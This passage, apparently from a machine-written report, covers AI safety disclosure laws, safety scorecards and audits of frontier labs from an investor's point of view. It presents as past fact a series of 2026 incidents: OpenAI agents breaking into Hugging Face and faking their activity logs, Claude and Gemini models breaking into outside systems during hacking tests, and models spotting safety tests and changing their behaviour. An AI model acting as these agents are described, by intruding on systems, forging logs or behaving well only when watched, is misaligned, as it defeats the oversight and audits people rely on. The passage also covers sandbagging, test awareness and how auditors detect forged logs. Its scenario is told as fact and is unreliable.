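Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 averaged that much about every eight minutes. A published finding that a lab had broken its own framework would probably cost the lab more than the fine.

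SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so investors' losses on a lab's shares would not make a risk catastrophic, however large they were.

Shareholders might benefit indirectly from the law's protection of staff. A lab may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers. Investors are not on that list, but a large lab must also run an anonymous internal channel and show the complaints and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Those directors would find it hard to claim later that nobody had told them about a danger, the kind of claim shareholders tested in the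 Blue Bell ice cream case.

### Why the 2026 break-ins did not count

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, caused either by an outsider obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or by the lab losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. A model that breaks into a company's computers and copies data without hurting anyone does not obviously fit any of them.

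Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

The clause on deception in SB 53 makes it arguable whether the Hugging Face case had to be reported. Later in August, METR, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The clause doesn't cover deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the faked logs did. The lab makes that judgement first, because it decides whether to file a report.

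On 24 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted a stricter version of a law it had once opposed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring labs to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. Better monitoring would help investors if it led a lab to discover incidents sooner, but investors would still depend on someone publishing the findings.

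OpenAI chose how much of the Hugging Face incident outsiders could check. It let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, which an investor judging its management would want to know. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits of labs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

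### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Labs will report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The law firm Davis Polk says this office will also enforce parts of the act. The department may pass reports to other agencies and will produce a yearly report from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

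Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. Wilson Sonsini notes that the reporting duties start in 2027 and the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. From then on, a lab with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the lab, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

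The auditor must also assess the lab's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of its framework have real authority. No other rule described here would give investors an outside assessment of those controls. The lab may redact the report before sending it to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. It then publishes a summary and the redacted copy (DLA Piper, 2026), so by default officials see no more of the audit than shareholders do. The lab must keep the audit report for as long as the model exists plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so an investigator could ask for the full text later.

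The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a chapter on safety and security. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two, according to the law firm BCLP. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

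| What the lab must report | To whom | How fast | Can the public read it? | Who checks it? | Can investors compare labs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California: safety framework | Everyone, on its website | Material changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | Partly, because all cover the same ten topics |
| California: new-model report | Everyone, on its website | By the release date | Yes, as summaries | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | Partly, because labs choose their own tests |
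| California: internal-use risk summary | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the lab's own schedule | No | Nobody routinely | No |
| California: critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only in anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | The office reviews reports | No |
| New York and Illinois: critical safety incident | State agencies | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not routinely; New York will produce a yearly report from 2028 | State officials, if they investigate | Unlikely |
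| Illinois: yearly audit, from 2028 | State officials and the public | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Yes, with redactions | An independent auditor | Partly, if auditors use similar methods |
| EU code: Model Report | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market | A summary at most | AI Office | No, though the AI Office can |
| EU code: serious incident | AI Office | Two to five days for the worst cases | No | AI Office | No |

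The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois matter less than they seem to, because both states closely followed California's law, and attacks like those of 2026 may not count as incidents there either. The deadlines also start at different times. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when a lab knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, described her state's deadline as starting when the lab determines that an incident has happened. A lab whose staff see warning signs for weeks before anyone draws a conclusion, as OpenAI's did, would have longer to report under Hochul's description.

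Investors will also struggle to compare what labs publish. California's law sets no particular standard for the disclosures and only requires labs to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Hochul promised frameworks with "standardized criteria" in her memo, but lawmakers then amended the New York act to bring it closer to California's. The EU code sets criteria that a framework must meet, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Labs send those frameworks to the AI Office, so its officials have documents that are easier to compare than any a shareholder can get.

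### One model under these rules

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, such a model needs special safeguards in case it deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its true abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the framework with the model's safety report, concluded that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, and accused the company of breaking SB 53.

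OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said its safety report had clarified that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone on long tasks (Fortune, 2026). So OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the same report in which it applied the rule.

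Investors in OpenAI's March funding round could have read both sides of this dispute in public documents before investing. They could not have settled it, because the answer depended on what OpenAI had meant by a sentence and on how autonomous the model was, but they could have asked the company for its evidence on autonomy.

Officials may have known more than investors. If OpenAI had assessed the risks of using the model internally, California should have received a summary. Under the EU code, the AI Office should have received a Model Report before the European launch. New York and Illinois would have received nothing, because their laws had not taken effect.

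SB 53 requires labs to publish only summaries of their risk assessments, and this probably kept more of the evidence from shareholders than redactions did. A lab can leave most of the evidence out of a summary without telling readers what is missing. If it redacts a document that SB 53 makes it publish, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

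On 28 May OpenAI separated its legal promises from its other ones. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework for SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU. OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework remains in use and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. SB 53 penalises a lab for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI could now argue that this no longer covers a breach of the Preparedness Framework alone. It is still prohibited from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. An investor should therefore check which document a promise is in.

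If OpenAI released a similar model in 2028, an Illinois auditor would have to decide which reading of the disputed sentence was right. The auditor's decision would be more useful to an investor than another statement from either side.

### The first year of filings

Nobody outside the state government knows how many confidential reports California received in 2026, or how good they were. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has set up a web portal for them. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The office's first annual report is due from January 2027, with the information anonymised and aggregated. If the office keeps to its narrow reading of the law, the report may include very few incidents.

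Another California law, AB 2013, suggests how much labs disclose when a law doesn't specify the level of detail. It requires companies to describe the data on which they train their models. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI posted a short document of high-level descriptions, and Google posted one brief statement to cover all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Safety reports under SB 53 usually contain much more detail, because labs were already publishing long system cards before the law. A lab could cut much of that detail and still comply.

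Some critics think SB 53 was unlikely to produce good evidence. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law a "disclosure of intentions" and argues that reducing catastrophic risk takes demonstrated abilities and verified compliance. This is slightly unfair, because a lab must also summarise its results for each new model and faces penalties if it breaks its framework or misleads people about it. But the critics are right that the law does not provide for outside checks.

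*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach, in which labs, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and publish evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. But the report also says that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Its contributors include people who now work at the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few experts can check labs' claims and that labs can easily hire them.

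California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He also plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the same attack. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites news stories and Hugging Face's technical report, which any shareholder could have found.

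### Accords, auditors and the threat of a federal override

In 2025 California legislators also proposed two bills on outside checks of AI companies. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. Certification would have given investors a simple public signal, but it would also have moved part of the cost of accidents from shareholders to victims, which weakens a lab's reason to be careful. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let the public look them up and report misconduct. That would have helped an investor with an audit report from an unfamiliar auditor.

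On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, but shareholders could sue a listed company that falsely told them an outside auditor had approved its controls.

Congress could replace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Trump administration prefers a single federal law to separate state ones. As of September 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, so the state requirements remained in force. California can also let labs report incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead of its own, even if the state never receives those reports.

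A federal law might be better for investors than the existing rules, because one set of headings and deadlines would make labs easier to compare. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same basic parts in most of those rules, including published frameworks and risk assessments, but different deadlines for reporting incidents. A federal law could also be worse for investors if it kept the published frameworks but dropped the Illinois audits, which are the only check on AI labs in these statutes that does not depend on officials choosing to investigate.

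### Help by accident

These laws arguably help investors only by accident. Legislators wrote them to prevent mass death and huge damage, and set the threshold for incidents far above what would worry a shareholder. SB 53 does not require a lab to publish anything about a model until it releases the model, even if a bad test result delays the release. The most sensitive reports go to officials who may not pass them on. The yearly summary will not name the models involved, as CalMatters pointed out, so an investor who reads about three incidents will not know which lab to ask.

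Investors rarely use labs' safety documents directly, but they do use the ratings and legal claims that other people base on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates the labs' published frameworks and names investors among the people who can use the results to assess their exposure to AI risks. Mandatory disclosure should also give raters more information. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for OpenAI's framework for reporting serious incidents and recorded "No information found". Since January 2026, SB 53 has required every large lab's framework to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

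Public documents matter even more in court. Shareholders who sue for securities fraud in the United States normally cannot demand a company's internal papers until a judge has found their complaint strong enough to proceed, so they have to build it from what is already public. Other plaintiffs also rely on public statements. Florida's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says in the complaint that the state has personal knowledge of the company's public statements and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief". A published framework gives a plaintiff a specific promise to compare with what the lab did. Plaintiffs might find something to use even in the vague filings under AB 2013, such as Google's statement that it might be training on copyrighted material and consumer information.

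Lawsuits could also make the documents worse. A lab that expects plaintiffs to read its framework has a reason to write commitments that are hard to break, and OpenAI's defence in February relied partly on a sentence it called ambiguous. SB 53 does not penalise vagueness. It also excuses a false statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which would usually cover an honest disagreement about what a sentence meant.

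The reply is persuasive for frameworks and new-model reports, which are public, have a named author and cover roughly the same topics at every lab. Investors cannot use incident reports and internal-use summaries in the same way, and those documents cover the subjects investors knew least about in 2026. California could reduce the gap, without publishing anything useful to an attacker, by naming each lab in its yearly report and giving the number of incidents the lab reported and how long the lab took to discover them. An investor could then ask why one lab took three days to discover an incident and another took three months.

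## Whether safety scorecards and audits can be trusted

Scorecards and audits could spare investors the work of judging each lab themselves, but they help only if careful labs usually do better on them than careless ones. To change how labs behave, they must also be quite accurate. In the earlier example of founders selling a lab, a grade gave the founders a reason to take care only if it was right more than about 81% of the time.

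### How the scorecards work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Institute staff gathered evidence until 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

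Anthropic ranked first in the index with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary, and one passage of the index still lists its grade as a C+.

The institute also campaigns on AI. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. The institute chose panel members without conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that Tallinn's investment affected the grades, but an investor would want to know about it.

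SaferAI's ratings are narrower and more detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic got the top score, 34%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them. It also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. These scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings.

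Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies a point for each of 100 facts they disclose about their main model. Only about a fifth of these concern risk tests, safeguards, incidents or oversight. Others cover things like the water used in training and the languages in the training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the criteria stricter. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but the other two scorecards do not cover it.

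| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 | Stanford index, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 35 |
| Google | C (2.01) | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 31 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | Not scored | Not scored |
| Alibaba | D− (0.87) | Not scored | 26 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Not scored | 32 |
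| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not scored | 18 |
| Amazon | Not scored | 18% | 39 |

### What rests on the labs' own word

All of SaferAI's evidence comes from the frameworks that labs write about themselves. Stanford's index uses what companies have made public, including reports that some of them write for it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged with the researchers scored considerably higher, so a score partly measures the effort a company puts into reporting. In 2025, 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers compiled the evidence on Anthropic, xAI and four others themselves.

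The AI Safety Index draws on more kinds of evidence, but only four of its 37 indicators are results of tests that outsiders ran on the models. A few more, such as those on incidents, military use and the treatment of whistleblowers, depend partly on journalism. Most of the rest come from company documents and survey answers. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

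Scorecards can be wrong when they rely on what companies say about themselves. In May 2024, xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, which had committed it to a public purpose. According to an evidence sheet that the Future of Life Institute prepared for its graders, xAI was still claiming the status in court a year later, before the change became public. Anyone who graded xAI's legal structure during that year from the company's statements would have got it wrong.

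Some grades take a lab's conduct into account. The index's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped somebody from criticising it. SaferAI deliberately leaves conduct out of its ratings. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, despite promising in its framework to share evaluation results. They concede that their method may overrate labs that promise a lot and do little, and underrate careful labs that write little down. They write that outsiders cannot tell these two kinds of lab apart without independent audits.

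The one useful effect of scorecards that deduct points for vague phrases such as "as appropriate" is to give labs a reason to be specific, if only to avoid some embarrassment. Lawsuits and laws such as SB 53 give labs a reason to be vague, because vague commitments are harder to break.

### Do they rank the labs alike?

The scorecards agree fairly well on how companies rank. The rank correlation between two scorecards is 1 if they put companies in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Using the scores in the table, it is 0.90 between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI, which have five companies in common. It is 0.79 between the AI Safety Index and Stanford, which share eight, and 0.54 between SaferAI and Stanford, which share six. With so few companies, moving one by a couple of places would change these figures a lot.

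Investors have had this problem before with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading ESG raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings, compared with more than 0.9 between the credit ratings of Moody's and Standard & Poor's. It attributed 56% of the disagreement to raters measuring the same thing differently, 38% to raters covering different things, and 6% to raters using different weights. It also found that a rater with a good opinion of a company overall tended to score it well in each category. The AI Safety Index could have the same weakness, since one expert may grade the same company in several domains.

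AI scorecards disagree for the same two main reasons. Differences in coverage explain why DeepSeek, which fails the AI Safety Index, scores higher than Meta on Stanford's index. The disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta is harder to explain, because the raters were assessing much the same companies on the same question. SaferAI scored them 20% and 21%, while AI Lab Watch, a site that also scored labs on safety, gave them 20% and 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their narrow focus on explicit commitments, where Google DeepMind's wording leaves the company more room.

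Where the raters agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and some of SaferAI's evidence, and it takes part of its material on safety research from AI Lab Watch. All the raters also read the same public documents, so they will tend to make the same mistakes.

### The best grades and the 2026 break-ins

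The AI Safety Index, published in July, covers evidence only up to 3 June, before the public knew that labs' models had been breaking into other organisations' systems. The four companies it graded highest, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have all since disclosed or confirmed incidents.

This doesn't show that good grades are a warning sign. These labs have some of the most capable models and run many hacking tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI searched their records after the Hugging Face attack, so they had more to report. The grades did not help investors foresee the incidents either. OpenAI led the risk assessment domain because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with many outside testers. But the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Claude and Gemini all began in hacking tests, and none of the 37 indicators covers whether a lab's test machines are cut off from the internet.

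The details of the index were more useful than the overall grades. The Future of Life Institute reported that outside testing of an OpenAI model finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company, and urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before such use begins. It gave all three leaders a D+ or D for existential safety, the domain that includes controls on models in internal use. An investor who read these details would have had a relevant warning about all three companies, but no help in choosing between them.

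The overall grades also barely reflected a change that the reviewers themselves thought serious. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) made the retreat its headline. Yet Anthropic scored 2.66, up from 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 edition, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored higher than they had a year before. The institute changed some indicators in between, so the editions are not strictly comparable, but someone who followed only the overall scores would not have learned that the companies had weakened their pledges.

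Two newer rankings are based on tests of the models instead of company paperwork. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. Those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. Google's documented safety practices are far ahead of xAI's, but their models were about equally easy to break in this test.

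The security firm Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026, with 17 tests of how models behave when they act on their own. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that one test measures how often a model cheats to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's best models 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In another test, attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for a model from Nvidia. A single grade for Google would hide the differences between its models and between the two risks.

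Tests like these give more direct evidence of a lab's conduct than a scorecard based on documents, but they measure a model's behaviour, which is only part of a lab's safety practice. A test of GPT-6.2 Astra cannot show whether OpenAI's managers overruled their safety staff before releasing the model.

### Do investors use them?

No fund or index provider is publicly known to base decisions on any of these scorecards, though some funds may use them privately. SaferAI and Wan et al. both list investors among the possible users of their scorecards. The big share indices choose companies mainly by size and how easily their shares trade, so an F from the Future of Life Institute would not keep a lab out of them.

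A fund has good reasons to hesitate before relying on safety grades. A bond rating predicts the chance of default, and an agency can compare its past ratings with thousands of outcomes. Nobody has defined what event a C+ for safety predicts, and with only nine graded companies and a handful of serious incidents, nobody can yet calculate how often the grades are right. The 81% threshold in the earlier example therefore can't be checked. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

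A fund could still use the detail in a scorecard when it negotiates. SaferAI calculated that a company adopting the best commitment any of its peers had made on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. The gap is widest in governance. An investor could show a lab those commitments and ask why it has not adopted one, and the lab could hardly call it impractical when a rival has already made it.

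### When the rated company pays

Most scorecards cost labs nothing, since charities and universities produce them. An audit is expensive, and somebody has to pay.

Credit ratings show how outside assessments can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the rating agencies agreed closely with each other, but they were all wrong about mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The banks that assembled the securities chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that was too strict could lose business.

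The crisis alone can't separate the effect of who paid for ratings from the effects of bad models and a housing bubble, but an older episode comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while it charged investors, and rose to match them when it began charging issuers.

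Audits can be more reliable when the audited company doesn't choose the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and measured some of the plants again to check the auditors' work. Those auditors made far fewer false reports, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

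Outside review of AI labs is closer to the old system in Gujarat. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that developers including OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay outside testers. Even under the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, the lab hires the auditor. A state could instead charge every large lab a fee, put the money in a common fund and choose the auditors itself. But, again, labs can easily hire the few people who are qualified. One of the Stanford index's researchers started a job at Google in October 2025, though the team had already settled the scores and another researcher reviewed his contributions.

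The independent rankings have commercial ties too. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, but it is also releasing 12 new safety tests that it developed with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, and publishing that result counts in Gray Swan's favour.

### What auditors would see

People use the word audit for anything from a week of testing to an inspection of a whole company. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest resembles the outside testing that labs already commission, with limited time and access. At each higher level the auditor sees more and relies less on what the lab says. The highest would be continuous and would catch a lab, or a model, that was trying to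 deceive the auditor, so it could support a treaty between governments that don't trust each other. The institute recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as the near-term goal for the most advanced, and does not think the top levels are feasible yet.

Audit levels would help investors because a clean report means little unless they know how thoroughly the auditor checked. Accountants make the same distinction when they review quarterly figures lightly and audit annual accounts in full.

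Outsiders already review parts of labs' work under varied terms.

| Reviewer | Who pays | What it sees | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing contractors such as Irregular | The lab | The tests it runs, and their transcripts | Depends on contracts that are rarely public |
| METR, a non-profit | Donors; labs provide free model access | Unreleased models, and sometimes internal evidence | Its own reports, occasionally after the lab has approved the text |
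| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | Selected findings |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The lab | Whether the lab follows its framework, and its internal controls | The lab publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| Embedded evaluators | Not clear from public reports | Not clear from public reports | Not clear from public reports |

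METR does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on them for access. When it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. Later that year, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but published its objections to parts of the argument. That review is the closest existing example of what investors would want from an auditor, but it covered only a single report about sabotage risk.

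METR and Redwood Research also disclosed the limits OpenAI set on their review of the Hugging Face attack. An investor should read about such limits first in an audit report, because a lab can influence an honest auditor's findings by choosing the question the auditor answers.

The UK institute has public money and experts who can test models for dangerous skills, but it cannot compel a lab to give it access. It has said from the start that it does not aim to declare any system safe. It works for the government and has no duty to shareholders. If it privately warned a lab about a weakness, it might be right to keep the warning secret until the lab had fixed it, and investors would be among the last to hear.

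### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. An evaluator who is there every day can see things that a visitor with prepared questions would miss. For example, OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and an independent evaluator working there might have asked more questions about them.

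OpenAI appears to have begun embedding evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, published the day Anthropic listed in November, mentions "OpenAI's new somewhat embedded evaluators". The word "somewhat" suggests that the arrangement falls short of what he had hoped for. No comparable report has appeared of evaluators working inside Anthropic, but they may just not have published anything.

How much the promise is worth to an investor depends on its terms. An evaluator who can read internal messages but needs the lab's permission to publish is more like a consultant. One who can publish freely but sees only what managers choose to show is not much better placed than a journalist. The lab could also end the arrangement, and neither company is known to have promised to explain publicly why. A lab that wanted investors to rely on its evaluators could put these terms in writing, including a fixed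 period of appointment, the right to publish a yearly opinion and a requirement that the lab announce any early dismissal. Listed companies already have to announce a change of accountant on Form 8-K.

Evaluators who spend years inside a lab may come to share its outlook. Accounting has the same problem, and US rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years.

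### A model that knows it is being tested

More access does not solve the hardest problem, which is that auditors usually watch a model in situations they have set up, and the model may recognise the test. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the auditor will report the good behaviour accurately and the reader will draw the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic has told investors that its models' ability to detect tests limits its own safety assessments. OpenAI also says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report by The Decoder that AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news feed carried in December 2026. At least once, the problem has stopped an outside reviewer from giving an opinion. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in February 2026. The model so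 often said it thought it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its real character without lengthy further work. Apollo and Anthropic agreed that Apollo would give no formal assessment, and Anthropic disclosed this and released the model.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, how much this undermines the audit depends on the claim the auditor is checking. Stelling and colleagues describe the three arguments labs typically use to show that a model is safe: it lacks the dangerous skill, safeguards would stop it from doing harm, or it is unlikely to attempt harm.

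A model's ability to recognise tests most weakens the claim that it is unlikely to attempt harm, because the auditor needs to know what the model would do when it thinks nobody is watching. Researchers can look for the part of a model's internal activity that represents "this is a test", suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and saw somewhat more misbehaviour. The method may improve, but an auditor can't be sure of having suppressed all of that activity.

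A claim that a model lacks a skill is easier to check. The model might deliberately do badly on a test, but an auditor with enough access can retrain it to try harder and see whether its score jumps. The claim about safeguards is easier still to check. The auditor can hire people to attack the filters, as FAR.AI did, or instruct a model to get past the lab's monitoring and count how often it succeeds. These tests measure the safeguards directly, so the auditor doesn't have to assume the model has good intentions. Investors can therefore put more trust in an opinion on a lab's safeguards than in one on its model's character.

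Advocates of audits also reply that much of what matters about a lab does not depend on how a model would behave. An auditor can check whether the lab ran the tests it reported, how many transcripts people read, and whether the test machines could reach the internet. The auditor can find out whether leadership overruled the safety staff and how many days passed between the first alert and a decision. A model cannot invalidate these checks by behaving well during tests. Such checks could have caught the faulty network settings behind Anthropic's break-ins.

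This reply is right about incidents but gives less assurance about danger. An auditor who checks only whether a lab follows its own framework will give a clean report to a lab that follows a weak one, and SaferAI rates most frameworks as weak. Boeing and its regulator had many procedures in place before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Process checks also work best against failures that somebody has already thought of, and before July 2026 few people were thinking about the network settings of test machines.

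The records need protection too, because agents can fake their own activity logs, as OpenAI's did during the Hugging Face attack. As models write more of a lab's code and run more of its systems, they will produce more of the evidence an auditor relies on. An auditor can check for this by comparing the agents' logs with records the agents could not have altered, such as network traffic stored by a separate company. A report that doesn't say where its records came from should carry less weight with investors, whoever signed it.

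## Trade secrets and security as limits on disclosure

An auditor who reads a lab's records usually cannot publish them, because labs protect much of their safety evidence as trade secrets and some of it would help an attacker. Both are often good reasons to withhold evidence, but labs withhold more than these reasons justify.

### What counts as a trade secret

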